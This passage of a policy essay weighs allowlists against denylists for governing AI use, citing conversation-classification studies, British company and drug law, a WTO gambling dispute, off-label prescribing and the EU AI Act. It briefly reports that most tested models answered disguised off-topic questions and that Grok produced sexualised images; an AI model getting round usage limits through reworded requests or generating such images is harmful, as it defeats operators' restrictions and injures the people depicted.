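0.9³ ≈ 73%

of the time. The audience would probably be the hardest part, because users seldom say who will read the answer and can lie if asked.

Even a perfect table of this kind would not keep out the fraudulent text message, because both it and a genuine reminder to collect a prescription are messages about pharmacy services for adult customers. They differ in purpose, so the author would need to add a fourth column for purpose. With 20 purposes, the table would have two million entries, and the most important column would depend on users being honest about their purpose.

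### What happened when researchers sorted real conversations

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts AI use into tasks to measure how people use Claude, not to decide what they may do. Its founding paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), matched each of a million Claude conversations from one week in December 2024 to the most relevant O*NET task.

A model first screened out conversations that couldn't involve an occupational task. The full list of tasks was too long to show to Claude at once, so the researchers arranged it as a tree. They grouped tasks with similar meanings, had Claude name each group, and then grouped the groups. The tree had 12 broad categories at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 tasks at the bottom. Claude sorted each conversation by starting at the top and choosing the best option at every level.

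People then checked 150 examples by hand. They accepted 95.3% of the labels at the top level, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the bottom. These are good scores, but the question was whether Claude's label was acceptable, and a conversation can have several acceptable labels. (Letting Claude choose up to three tasks per conversation made little difference to the overall results.)

A harder test is whether two methods of sorting agree. Handa and colleagues repeated the exercise by first grouping similar conversations and then matching each group to a task. They measured the correlation between the two methods' estimates of how common each kind of work was, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was at least 0.95 for broad occupational categories, but fell to as low as 0.70 for individual occupations and 0.47 for tasks.

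The drop may be partly due to the second sample, which covered different dates and included conversations with no link to an occupation. The researchers attribute it mostly to overlaps in O*NET, which lists troubleshooting a network problem and carrying out "initial debugging procedures" as separate tasks even though they are much the same work. They also point out that one conversation can involve several tasks.

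Other studies asked whether people agree with each other, or with a model, about the same conversation. Simple percentages can mislead here. If two people each tick three activities from O*NET's 332 and have none in common, they still agree about the other 326, or 98%. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If p is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and e is the share on which they would agree by luck, then

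κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Besides Tomlinson and colleagues, two recent studies report kappa. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) covers users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) examines, among other things, whether chatbots complete the tasks people give them.

| Study | What the judges decided | Judges | κ |
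|---|---|---|---|
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | Work, coursework or personal | Model and people | 0.82 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Which of 332 work activities | People | about 0.51 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Which of 332 work activities | Model and people | about 0.40 |
| *Adopt ≠ Adapt* | Whether the model completed the task | Two people | 0.25 |

The best score comes from the coarsest categories, tested on the 194 conversations left after the researchers dropped ambiguous ones. The model still labelled 15 personal conversations as work, since people often write about their own affairs the way they write at work. Categories this coarse are also of little use in an allowlist, because a list that included work, coursework and personal use would permit practically everything.

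Tomlinson and colleagues attribute their moderate scores to unclear boundaries between activities, and say that many cases have no clear "right answer". Having few options doesn't guarantee agreement either. The two judges in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* agreed on 62% of conversations, where chance alone would have produced about 49%. They differed mainly over chats with no concrete task, such as one where the user says "Hi" and the model asks how it can help.

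Every study had some material that didn't fit its task categories. Counts and colleagues classed about 8% of workplace prompts as ambiguous or "other", and Anthropic's 2026 classifier found no definite output in 7% of Claude conversations. Handa and colleagues removed such material before sorting, and much of what they removed was probably personal. Personal use is common; in the 2025 ChatGPT study, 73% of messages were unrelated to work. O*NET covers more of this use than one might expect, because planning one's own meals or holiday resembles the work of a dietitian or travel agent. But it can't list tasks that don't exist yet, and Anthropic expects that classifying Claude's work "will remain a moving target".

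O*NET's task list was also much too long. Handa and colleagues counted a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from five accounts, and fewer than a fifth of O*NET's tasks did. An allowlist based on it would have had thousands of entries that hardly anyone used, and would still have blocked requests for tasks it didn't include.

These studies overstate the difficulty of an allowlist in one way. If a system confuses two kinds of debugging and the list permits both, the user still gets help. Only confusion between a permitted use and a forbidden one matters, and none of the studies measured that.

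In other ways they make the separation look easier. The users had no reason to disguise what they wanted, and Lei and colleagues found that most models answered the majority of off-topic questions when the questions were disguised. Errors that cancel out in a count of a million conversations still matter to a customer whom the assistant wrongly refuses. Newer models will surely sort conversations more accurately than those of 2024 did, but they can't do much about cases where people disagree about the answer.

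### The reply from law

Lawyers may object that an allowlist needs only clear central cases and someone to decide the rest. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars. It is unclear whether it covers roller skates, but the rule can work for years before anyone has to decide. Trade agreements and company charters also rely on vague categories.

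This is largely right as a reply to worries about agreement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses *Snell*, an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". That hard case doesn't mean insurers should stop using the word, since most gardeners never install a trampoline. Similarly, the pharmacy's staff can recognise an ordinary question about a leaflet without a theory of what makes two tasks the same.

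Courts, however, hear both sides and give reasons. The American judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test what "landscaping" means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* objects that a model's answer presents one contestable reading as a fact about the language, and so pushes aside the rival readings in dispute. An assistant that enforces an allowlist would impose one reading in this way on every borderline request, and the customer might see only a refusal.

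A developer could at least make the readings consistent. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a prompt that has a model judge whether an AI's response complies with a rule. The prompt includes a warning that many rules are ambiguous and a strategy for interpreting them, as a court might adopt a canon of construction. That should help if two customers with the same request currently get different answers, but not if the strategy itself is poor.

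The bigger weakness of the legal reply is that it addresses vagueness, which was not the problem with containers. Translating a fraudulent text message is a central case of "translate", and every step in the example of the customer with the cough was a central case of explaining a leaflet. People can agree that a request fits a listed task even when fulfilling it would be unsafe.

The law combines broad permissions with prohibitions that override them. A driving licence permits someone to drive, but a separate offence of dangerous driving limits how they do it. A locksmith may open locks for a living, but the law against burglary still applies.

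### Where each list works

An allowlist works best when its author controls the possible outputs. A pharmacy, for example, can list its opening hours, its 8,000 checked translations and the named actions its agent may take. An allowlist works adequately for a business with a few purposes, because most customers need one of the listed services and the rest can phone.

Listing permitted tasks works badly for a developer that has to serve everybody. If the developer lists broad tasks such as "write", "explain" and "code", people agree reasonably well on which requests fit each one, and the list covers almost every use. But it permits so much that it needs a denylist to make it safe. If the developer lists narrower uses, it either leaves out many good ones or has too many to finish listing.

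Denylists are vague in the same way. The pharmacy's denylist forbids diagnosis, but if a customer asks whether her cough is anything to worry about, some pharmacists would call an answer a diagnosis and others ordinary advice. Drafters also have to choose how broadly to define terms such as "weapons". Users can reword a forbidden request so that it seems permitted, and a series of permitted steps can produce a forbidden result.

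A denylist requires fewer boundaries than an allowlist, because only harmful uses need entries. Tasks that can contain other tasks, such as editing and translation, are also less of a problem. An entry such as "fraud" names a purpose, so it applies whether a user wants the fraudulent message written, edited or translated, though the system may still fail to recognise the fraud.

Allowlists and denylists lead to different results when a request is hard to classify. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gets 1,000 requests, of which 80 are hard to classify, in line with the share of ambiguous and other prompts that Counts and colleagues found, and two of those 80 are harmful. If the assistant treats all 80 as unlisted, under a denylist it helps 78 customers and two people who mean harm, while under an allowlist it refuses all 80. As with new uses, the better default depends on how much harm those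 two could do.

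## What happened in other fields of law that faced the same choice?

Lawmakers chose between allowlists and denylists long before general-purpose AI existed, and some later switched. Britain once limited companies to the activities they had listed and now lets them do anything lawful. It moved the other way on drugs, from a list of banned substances to a ban on a whole class with listed exemptions. Trade treaties and medicine approvals both rely on lists of what is allowed, but those lists bind very different parties.

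### Companies that could do only what they had listed

Under the Companies Act 1862, anyone who formed a British company had to state its objects, meaning the kinds of business it existed to carry on. The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company's objects were to make and sell railway carriages and other railway equipment, and to act as mechanical engineers and general contractors. It bought a concession for a railway in Belgium and hired a contractor named Riche to build it. The company later backed out, and Riche sued.

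In 1875 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that building a railway was outside the company's objects. Those objects included the phrase "general contractors", but the judges read it as limited by the engineering business listed next to it. The contract was therefore void, and even a unanimous shareholder vote couldn't make it valid. Lawyers call such an act *ultra vires*, or beyond the company's powers.

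The rule was meant to protect shareholders, who would know what the company could do with their money, and anyone dealing with the company, who could look up what it was able to agree to.

Lawyers responded by writing longer lists. Suppose there is a chance p that a company will one day want to enter some line of business, a loss L if its contracts there turn out to be void, and a cost c of adding the entry now. Adding it pays whenever

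p × L > c

If a company has a one in 1,000 chance of needing an entry and would lose £10,000 without it, the entry is worth £10. A clerk could copy it from the last client's document for much less. The company paid nothing extra for a broader list, so its lawyer had good reason to keep adding entries.

The House of Lords considered the result in *Cotman v Brougham* (1918). A rubber and tobacco company had agreed to underwrite an oil company's shares, which meant buying any that the public did not. Casemine's case summary, *Cotman v. Brougham*, reports that the rubber company's objects were listed under thirty heads, with a final clause providing that none of them limited any other. One head covered dealing in shares, so the judges held that the company had acted within its powers. This head resembled a container task, because a company that may deal in other companies' shares can take a stake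 in any business. Lord Wrenbury complained that drafters were burying a company's real objects under a mass of words, but the registrar had accepted the company's founding document, and the law made that acceptance conclusive.

Drafters later found a shorter clause, which let a company's directors decide what was on the list that was supposed to restrain them. In *Bell Houses v City Wall Properties* (1966), the Court of Appeal upheld a clause that let a property developer carry on any other business its directors thought would go well with its existing ones.

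Long lists still had gaps, and these could harm outsiders. Introductions Ltd was formed to provide services to overseas visitors but later turned to breeding pigs. Its documents included a power to borrow, and its bank lent it money. In 1969 the Court of Appeal held that borrowing had to serve a listed business. Pig breeding was not listed, so the bank could not enforce its security.

The Cohen Committee's *Report of the Committee on Company Law Amendment* (1945) had already called the doctrine "an illusory protection" for shareholders and a possible pitfall for everyone else. In its example, if a company ran taxis without having listed that business, the people who sold it the cars, and even the drivers, might have no right to payment. The committee recommended giving every company the same powers as an individual in its dealings with outsiders. The list would remain as a contract between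 the company and its shareholders about what the directors could do.

Parliament took more than sixty years to make companies' objects unrestricted by default. It made objects easier to change in 1948, but the Board of Trade foresaw serious difficulties with abolishing the doctrine that a company could not act outside them. When Britain joined the European Economic Community, it had to protect people who dealt with a company in good faith, which Estates Gazette describes as a partial abolition. A 1989 amendment let a company state that it was a general commercial company, as UK Corporator's *Objects Clause and Section 3A of the Companies Act 1985* explains. The *Companies Act 2006* then made a company's objects unrestricted unless its articles restrict them. The change took effect in October 2009, 134 years after Riche lost. Reed Smith's *Remember the memorandum* (2017) warned that older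 companies still faced uncertainty about how to interpret their existing objects.

Charities must still restrict their objects. This makes sense because donors give for a particular purpose, and a charity regulator can act if the trustees spend the money on something else. Ordinary shareholders mostly want a return, so few of them cared whether it came from rubber or oil.

When Britain abolished the allowlist for companies, it kept separate permissions for the few activities that seemed dangerous enough to need them. A company can add banking to its business without changing its constitution, but it still needs a banking licence. The pharmacy chain in the earlier examples is free to open a café, but it has to register every new pharmacy.

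An AI developer asked to list its model's permitted uses would have the same incentive as a Victorian company's lawyer to write the list broadly. The broad uses on xAI's card for Grok-1 suggest how such a list might read. The comparison fails on remedies, because a court could declare Ashbury's contract void and put the parties roughly back where they started, but it can't take back instructions for poisoning someone once a model has given them.

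### Drugs that appeared faster than anyone could ban them

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 is a denylist that names some controlled drugs individually and defines others as chemical families. Chemists learned to change a banned molecule slightly, so that the new one had a similar effect but was not on the list. Shops sold the results openly as "legal highs". In 2014, European countries reported 101 new substances to the EU's drugs agency.

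The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 reversed the default. It forbids anyone to produce or supply any psychoactive substance for human consumption unless the substance is exempt. A substance is psychoactive if it can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The exemptions include alcohol, tobacco, caffeine, food, medicines, and drugs that the 1971 Act already controls. Possession is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody.

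Let C be the class of psychoactive substances, E the exemptions and X everything a shop might sell. The Act permits

(X \ C) ∪ E

This is the same formula as for a usage policy with approved exceptions, but with C, a class defined by a test, in place of D, a list that somebody has to keep up to date. A new molecule that meets the test is illegal to sell as soon as it is invented. In the earlier formula for harmful uses left open, r × h × T, the delay T for a new drug therefore falls to zero, at least in theory.

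The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared the position before and after the ban.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 16–59 who had used a new psychoactive substance in the past year (England and Wales) | 244,000 (2015/16) | 121,000 (2017/18) |
| People aged 16–24 who had done so | 162,000 (2015/16) | 70,000 (2017/18) |
| People aged 16–59 who had used nitrous oxide | 2.3% (2013/14) | 2.3% (2017/18) |
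| New psychoactive substances found in samples sent to a Welsh testing project | 128 (year before) | 73 (year after) |
| Substances identified in the UK for the first time | 8 (2015/16) | 8 (2016/17) |

Open sales largely ended. Police found 332 retailers that had stopped selling the substances, and 31 specialist shops had closed. By August 2017, all but three of 104 British websites in the trade had closed, cleared their stock or moved abroad. Police made 492 arrests in the first six months, and there were about 270 prosecutions, according to the review.

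The campaign group Transform read the same review as an admission of "extensive failure". Its *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) pointed out that street dealers had taken over from the shops, new drugs kept appearing, and use had not fallen among children or homeless people. The Home Office accepted most of this but concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims.

On balance, the Home Office has the stronger case on casual users, although its evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The ban applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group. Many shops had closed before the Act came into force, and in December 2016 ministers moved an important group of synthetic cannabinoids onto the older list, which carries heavier penalties. Related deaths fell in England and Wales but rose in Scotland. Use continued in prisons and increased in some.

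On Transform's point about new drugs, the Act did close the legal gap, because a substance first seen in 2017 was already illegal to sell when it appeared. But it did not stop people from inventing new substances. The Home Office suggests that chemists may still have been designing drugs to avoid the older Act's stiffer penalties or the laws of other countries.

### What counts as psychoactive

Replacing a list with a test moved the arguments from Parliament to the courts. Nitrous oxide (laughing gas) caused the most trouble because caterers use it to whip cream and dentists use it to relieve pain. Some defendants argued that it was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal ruled that this depends on the product, and that canisters are not medicines if they were not made for medical purposes and are sold purely for recreation. It also rejected other defendants' argument that the gas was not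 psychoactive. Defendants in synthetic cannabinoid cases challenged the laboratory evidence, and the Crown Courts ruled against them too.

The prosecution won these disputes, but "poppers" (alkyl nitrites) show that the definition was unclear at the boundary. Two months before the Act took effect, the government's drug advisers concluded that it did not cover poppers, because they relax blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly. Ministers agreed, although many people who had used poppers would have considered them psychoactive.

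The test also takes work to apply, so a prosecution over a new drug may have to wait even though the law applies to the drug immediately. A laboratory must match a seized sample to a reference substance, and someone must have shown that the substance is psychoactive. If nobody has tested it yet, the police have to decide whether the case justifies commissioning the work.

Listing the exemptions proved easier. By 2018 Parliament had not amended them, and the Home Office knew of no exempt trade that the Act had harmed. People consume many psychoactive substances, but the ones that most of society wants to keep legal are few and familiar. Ranum's point that there are fewer good programs than bad ones therefore applies here too, partly because the Act, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Have legislative changes curbed use of 'legal highs'?* notes, bans substances regardless of their potential to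 cause harm. If somebody discovered a milder and safer alternative to coffee, it would be illegal to sell for its psychoactive effect until someone exempted it, and few people would notice the loss.

Ministers have also kept adding to the older denylist. They put nitrous oxide on it in November 2023, which made possession for recreational use a crime. In January 2025 they added a generic definition of nitazenes, a family of very strong synthetic opioids, after listing several individually the year before. Britain therefore uses the class ban for drugs nobody has assessed and the list for those it has decided warrant heavier penalties. According to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office*, the government has no plans to change either regime substantially.

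Help with biological weapons is a comparable class for AI, because the people who should have access are few and identifiable. Most other misuse is harder to detect from the text alone, since the fraudulent pharmacy message and a genuine reminder may be nearly identical. A laboratory, by contrast, can test a molecule without knowing who will buy it. The closest drug equivalent is nitrous oxide, because how it is used depends on the customer. It produced the longest arguments, and there was no measurable fall in its use.

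### Services that governments agreed to open

The World Trade Organization's agreement on services, the GATS, took effect in 1995. Each member's schedule lists the service sectors it promises to open to foreign suppliers, along with any limits it wants to keep. The government remains mostly free to shut foreign suppliers out of sectors it has not listed. Trade lawyers call this a positive list. It is an allowlist of commitments that binds the government that wrote it.

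Here a broad entry commits the government that writes it to more, so governments had good reason to write narrow ones. But in April 1994, when online betting hardly existed, the United States listed "other recreational services (except sporting)" and entered no limits on supplying them from abroad. Antigua and Barbuda, which had licensed online betting companies, argued that this entry covered gambling and that American laws against remote betting violated the commitment. The United States replied that it had made no such commitment, because the entry excluded sporting services and "sporting" included gambling.

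The first panel to hear the case consulted 13 dictionary definitions and decided that the ordinary meaning of "sporting" did not include gambling. The WTO Appellate Body called this approach too mechanical. Some of the dictionaries did connect the word with betting, and the entry was ambiguous because neither the rest of the American schedule nor the treaty's purpose settled which meaning applied.

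The judges resolved it using a classification of services. During the negotiations, officials had circulated a list of 11 sectors and more than 150 subsectors, matched to a much more detailed United Nations scheme. The American schedule copied the list's structure, and earlier drafts had said that its commitments followed the list's coverage unless they stated otherwise. The UN scheme divides "sporting and other recreational services" into two branches and puts gambling under "other recreational services". The United States had excluded only the sporting branch, so its commitments covered gambling.

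Several other governments had excluded gambling by name, so the United States could have done the same. The judges also upheld the finding that a ban on remote supply limits the number of suppliers, since it sets that number at zero. Irwin and Weiler (2008) agree with this reading of the treaty's market-access rules but criticise the reasoning behind it for "a textual fetish and a policy phobia". The complaint is fair, since the fate of a country's gambling laws depended so heavily on a numbered subclass. But letting a government explain later what it had privately meant is not obviously better, because its trading partners could not then rely on anything in its list.

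The United States had a partial defence, that it could restrict gambling to protect public morals. That failed too, because it had not shown that it treated foreign and domestic companies alike when they took remote bets on horse races. It did not change its laws to comply. In 2007 it began withdrawing the commitment, which obliged it to offer compensation to other members. Antigua asked to retaliate by over $3.4 billion, and arbitrators allowed up to $21 million a year.

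The scope of a positive list can also grow without anyone editing it. In a 2009 dispute over China's entry for distributing sound recordings, the WTO Appellate Body held that the entry covered music sent over the internet as well as discs, because its terms were generic enough that what they covered could change over time. An allowlist is supposed to exclude whatever its author did not foresee, but it fails to do so when an entry is broad enough to cover new things.

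Some later treaties use denylists, which open every service except those listed. Their drafters worried about services that did not exist yet. The 2016 treaty between Canada and the European Union lists its exceptions but also excludes new services that do not fit the UN's 1991 classification, so those services are not open by default.

The UN scheme solves a problem that the lists of AI tasks in the previous section could not. Its categories cover every good and service, and each service belongs to exactly one, whereas a single request to a model can fit many descriptions. The WTO judges reasoned that a schedule could not work otherwise, since the same service might be open under one entry and closed under another. But the scheme can give each service a single category only because it classifies businesses. It treats translation as one service whatever the text, so it can help decide whether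 a foreign translation agency may compete but not whether to translate a threat. Unlike a government's list, a developer's list also usually has no readers with the money and motive to challenge it.

### Medicines used for purposes nobody approved

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a medicine must show the Food and Drug Administration that it is safe and effective for particular conditions. The approved conditions, called indications, go on the label, and the company may not promote the medicine for any others. Doctors may still prescribe it for whatever they judge appropriate, subject to the law on negligence. Using a medicine outside its approved terms is called off-label prescribing. The same list of indications is thus an allowlist for the seller and little more than advice for the doctor. (AI law borrows part of this approach when it ties a provider's duties to a product's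 intended purpose.)

Doctors use that freedom often. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, compared the reasons American doctors gave for prescribing 160 common medicines in 2001 with the approved uses on the labels. They estimated that 21% of use was off-label and that 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support, which works out to about 15% of all use. For gabapentin, an epilepsy medicine, 83% of use was off-label.

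Eguale and colleagues (2012) found a lower rate of off-label prescribing in *Drug, Patient, and Physician Characteristics Associated With Off-label Prescribing in Primary Care*. They studied 113 family doctors in Quebec whose record system required a reason for every prescription. Eleven per cent of prescriptions were off-label, and 79% of those, or nearly 9% of all prescriptions, lacked strong evidence. The two studies covered different medicines and used different standards of evidence, so little can be learned from comparing their rates about whether Canadian doctors are more careful.

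A later study by the same group, *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (2016), found that among about 46,000 patients, off-label prescriptions led to harmful side effects at a rate 44% higher than prescriptions for approved uses, after adjusting for differences between patients. But when strong evidence supported the off-label use, the rate was not significantly higher. This suggests that the risk depended on whether there was good evidence for the use, and that the label was an imperfect record of that evidence.

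The label is imperfect because a company has to pay for the trials needed to add a use to it. Once a medicine's patent expires and rivals sell cheap copies, no single company has much reason to pay for them. Children are especially affected because companies long avoided testing medicines on them. In *Off-label Drug Use in Hospitalized Children* (2007), Shah and colleagues found that 79% of patients at 31 American children's hospitals had received at least one medicine off-label. A rule that restricted doctors to the uses on the label would have denied many of those children ordinary treatment.

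Leaving doctors free to prescribe medicines for unapproved uses gives sellers a reason to influence them. In 2004 Warner-Lambert, by then part of Pfizer, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $430 million over its promotion of gabapentin for unapproved uses. Prosecutors said it had promoted the medicine as a treatment for bipolar disorder even after a study found a placebo worked as well or better. The limit on promotion by sellers has weakened somewhat since. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned a sales representative's conviction, holding that the government could not prosecute truthful speech about a lawful off-label use.

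A developer that advertises a model for a few tested purposes while customers use it for anything would have an arrangement similar to off-label prescribing. That works tolerably in medicine because a doctor stands between the seller and the patient. The doctor is trained, can lose a licence, owes the patient a duty of care and leaves a written record. Most chatbot users have nobody in that position, although verified access for security professionals comes close. A medicine's molecule also stays the same after approval, whereas a developer may replace a model several times a year.

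### What decided the outcomes

| Field | Who drafted the entries | How to tell whether an item is covered | Whom the list bound | How fast new items appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | The company | A judge interpreted the clause | The company, at the expense of those it dealt with | Slowly |
| Drugs | Parliament and ministers | Laboratory test | Anyone who made or supplied them | About two a week in Europe in 2014 |
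| Services | The government making the promise | UN classification | That government | Slowly, until the internet |
| Medicines | The seller, with a regulator's approval | The condition on the prescription | The seller | Whenever doctors tried a new use |

Companies and medicine makers both gain from a longer list, and both write the first draft. Company lists grew until they meant almost nothing, while medicine labels stayed so short that doctors routinely prescribe outside them. The lists differ because of the cost of adding an entry, which is c in the formula p × L > c. A company lawyer could add an object at almost no cost, but a medicine maker has to run trials, which can cost many millions, and a regulator has to accept the results.

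A high price per entry makes the entries more reliable, but it also keeps out good uses that nobody will pay to test. Suppose each entry on an AI developer's list cost £200,000 in testing. The developer would leave off a use that would bring in £50,000, however safe it was and however much a few customers needed it. If each entry cost £200, the developer would list that use and probably a thousand others, with little testing of any of them.

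How much the omissions matter depends on whom the list binds. Medicine can tolerate a short list because doctors don't have to follow it. Company law once held companies to their lists so strictly that a taxi driver might lose his wages over a missing entry, but it eventually reduced the lists' effect on outsiders. Today, directors who ignore the limits in a company's articles still breach their duty, but the taxi driver is paid. Similarly, an AI developer could be held responsible for an agent that exceeds its list, without penalizing the customer who relied on the agent.

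A rule can keep up with new cases that arrive quickly if there is a good test for recognising them. New drugs arrived much faster than new kinds of company, yet the class ban covered them because a laboratory could recognise a new member of the class. Approvals for automated vehicles can list roads and weather, which are also fairly easy to recognise. New uses of a general-purpose model arrive quickly, and most lack such a test.

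## How do existing AI laws use the two kinds of list?

The European Union and China both require AI providers to state what their products are for, but neither forbids people from using a general-purpose model for something its provider did not mention. Their bans are denylists, and a statement of permitted uses mainly affects what a provider or its customers must do.

### Banned practices and high-risk uses in the EU

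The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current text. Article 5 bans ten practices, including scoring people on their social behaviour, building facial recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet, and inferring employees' emotions at work.

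Most entries are narrow. The entry on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, and it exempts medical and safety uses. A shop that reads its customers' moods from their faces is therefore outside the ban, although the Act treats its system as high-risk.

One entry contains an allowlist. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for three purposes: finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating people suspected of serious offences. A court or an independent authority must also approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the results. This is a denylist with exceptions, (X \ D) ∪ E, but a court or independent authority, rather than an AI company, decides what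 goes into E.

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and border control. The Act permits these uses under certain conditions. The provider (whoever supplies the system under their own name) must manage the system's risks, test it and document it. The deployer (an organisation or professional that uses the system) must assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet, because the Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

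A system in the eight areas is exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk and does only a limited job, such as a "narrow procedural task" or preparation for a person's assessment. A system that profiles people is never exempt. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, but it must record its reasons and register the system.

A use on neither list needs no approval. Some transparency rules still apply, for example to deepfakes, but the Act's default is permission.

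The European Commission can add a use to the high-risk list without new legislation, but only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. Parliament and the member states must amend the Act to add a high-risk use in any other area or to add a new ban. The EU can therefore respond fastest in the areas where lawmakers already expected problems.

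### Why the intended purpose matters

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales materials. If a company's manual called its software a scheduling tool but its advertisements promoted it for shortlisting job applicants, shortlisting would also be an intended purpose.

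A provider that adds recruitment to its system's purposes takes on all the duties for high-risk systems, so providers have a different incentive from the lawyers who drafted Victorian companies' objects. A provider that doesn't expect to earn much from recruiters will leave recruitment out or expressly exclude it.

Article 25 covers customers who use the system for recruitment anyway. Suppose the pharmacy chain buys a general-purpose assistant for its head office. The supplier sells the assistant for drafting letters and summarising documents, but the personnel department starts using it to rank job applicants. This change of intended purpose makes the system high-risk, so the Act now treats the chain as the provider, with a provider's duties.

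The original supplier stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must still give the chain technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and let it test the system. The supplier can avoid these duties with one sentence clearly specifying in advance that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so a cautious supplier will include it.

Under the Act, that sentence mostly determines who must meet a provider's obligations, though it reads like a denylist entry. The Act still lets the chain rank applicants if it meets those obligations without the supplier's help, but the supplier's contract might forbid it. It is also unclear how much use amounts to a change of purpose. A department that ranks every applicant has surely made one, but a manager who once pastes in two CVs and asks which is better written may not have.

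The nearest thing to an allowlist in the Act is Article 26, which requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions. If the chain buys software made for ranking applicants, and the instructions cover only that, the chain can't use it to choose whom to make redundant. This limit is workable because the software has one job and someone has tested it for that job, whereas a general-purpose model has no such list of tested jobs.

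### What providers of general-purpose models must write down

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build on them. For general-purpose models, Annex XI sets out what the provider must document for regulators, and Annex XII sets out what it must tell companies that build on the model. Both require the provider to state the tasks the model "is intended to perform" and the usage policies that apply, so the provider has to describe its model in the style of both an allowlist and a denylist.

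Most providers need some guidance on how to describe the tasks of a model that can attempt almost any task. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) contains a form that providers can fill in. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Under "Intended uses", the form gives the provider a choice of three answers, with a recommended length of 200 words:

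- the uses it intends, such as translation, data analysis, programming assistance or a "variety of natural language tasks";
- the uses it restricts or prohibits, beyond those that the law already bans;
- "N/A", if either description would be incompatible with the model's licence.

A provider can therefore answer a question about intended tasks by listing prohibited ones. In the next field, the provider can likewise describe the AI systems its model can be built into, or those it should not be built into.

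Read literally, Annex XI requires more than a list of prohibited uses, since such a list doesn't say what a model is for. But readers lose little when the list replaces a description of intended uses. The form's examples of intended uses are nearly all container tasks. A company that wants to build on a model learns hardly anything from "variety of natural language tasks", but it could learn from a list of restrictions that its product is not allowed.

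Outsiders can't easily find out which answer most providers choose. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it, and the Act protects it as confidential. OpenAI's customers request the documentation through a contact form, according to the company's help page *EU AI Act*. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to produce these documents unless the model poses a systemic risk, a category that mainly covers the most capable models.

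The available public material doesn't suggest a move towards allowlists. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model card for an open-weight model, links to separate documents on the AI Act. The card itself describes the model's abilities and requires users to accept a usage policy, but it doesn't list intended uses. It advises people to treat the models as "assistive tools rather than definitive sources of information", which limits how far they should trust an answer but doesn't restrict what they ask about.

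The choice of answer makes little legal difference. Neither a list of intended uses nor "N/A" excludes any use by itself, because the Act doesn't penalise anyone for using a general-purpose model for a task missing from its documentation. Only the list of restricted uses can exclude a use, and only if a licence or contract makes it binding.

### How the EU added nudification to its denylist

Nudification apps use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. One such app, DeepNude, appeared in 2019, so the technology was publicly known when lawmakers negotiated the AI Act. The version they adopted in 2024 required labels on deepfakes but did not ban nudification apps.

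The sexualised images that Grok produced from late December 2025 changed that. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) attributes the ban to worldwide outrage over them. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus a month earlier, mainly to simplify the Act and delay parts of it, so lawmakers could add the ban to a bill already in progress.

| Date | Step | Days since 25 December 2025 |
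|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2026 | Deadline for member states' comments on a draft | 63 |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and member states reach a political agreement | 133 |
| 8 July 2026 | Signature | 195 |
| 27 July 2026 | Entry into force | 214 |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban starts to apply | 342 |

Ireland, an early supporter, asked for a new prohibition in Article 5 but warned that careless drafting could have unintended consequences, according to comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Members of the European Parliament proposed a ban in their own amendments, according to the Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The remaining dates come from the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) and Digital Policy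 Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

Eleven months is quick for legislation. It equals the shortest interval found earlier for developers' policies, which was the time Anthropic took to publish guidelines on agents. But it is a best case, because the bill already existed and few politicians wanted to defend the apps. The delay (T in the formula r × h × T) was more than seven years if counted from DeepNude's release. Most of that time passed before a scandal prompted lawmakers to act, and a faster procedure for amending the Act would not have shortened that part of the delay.

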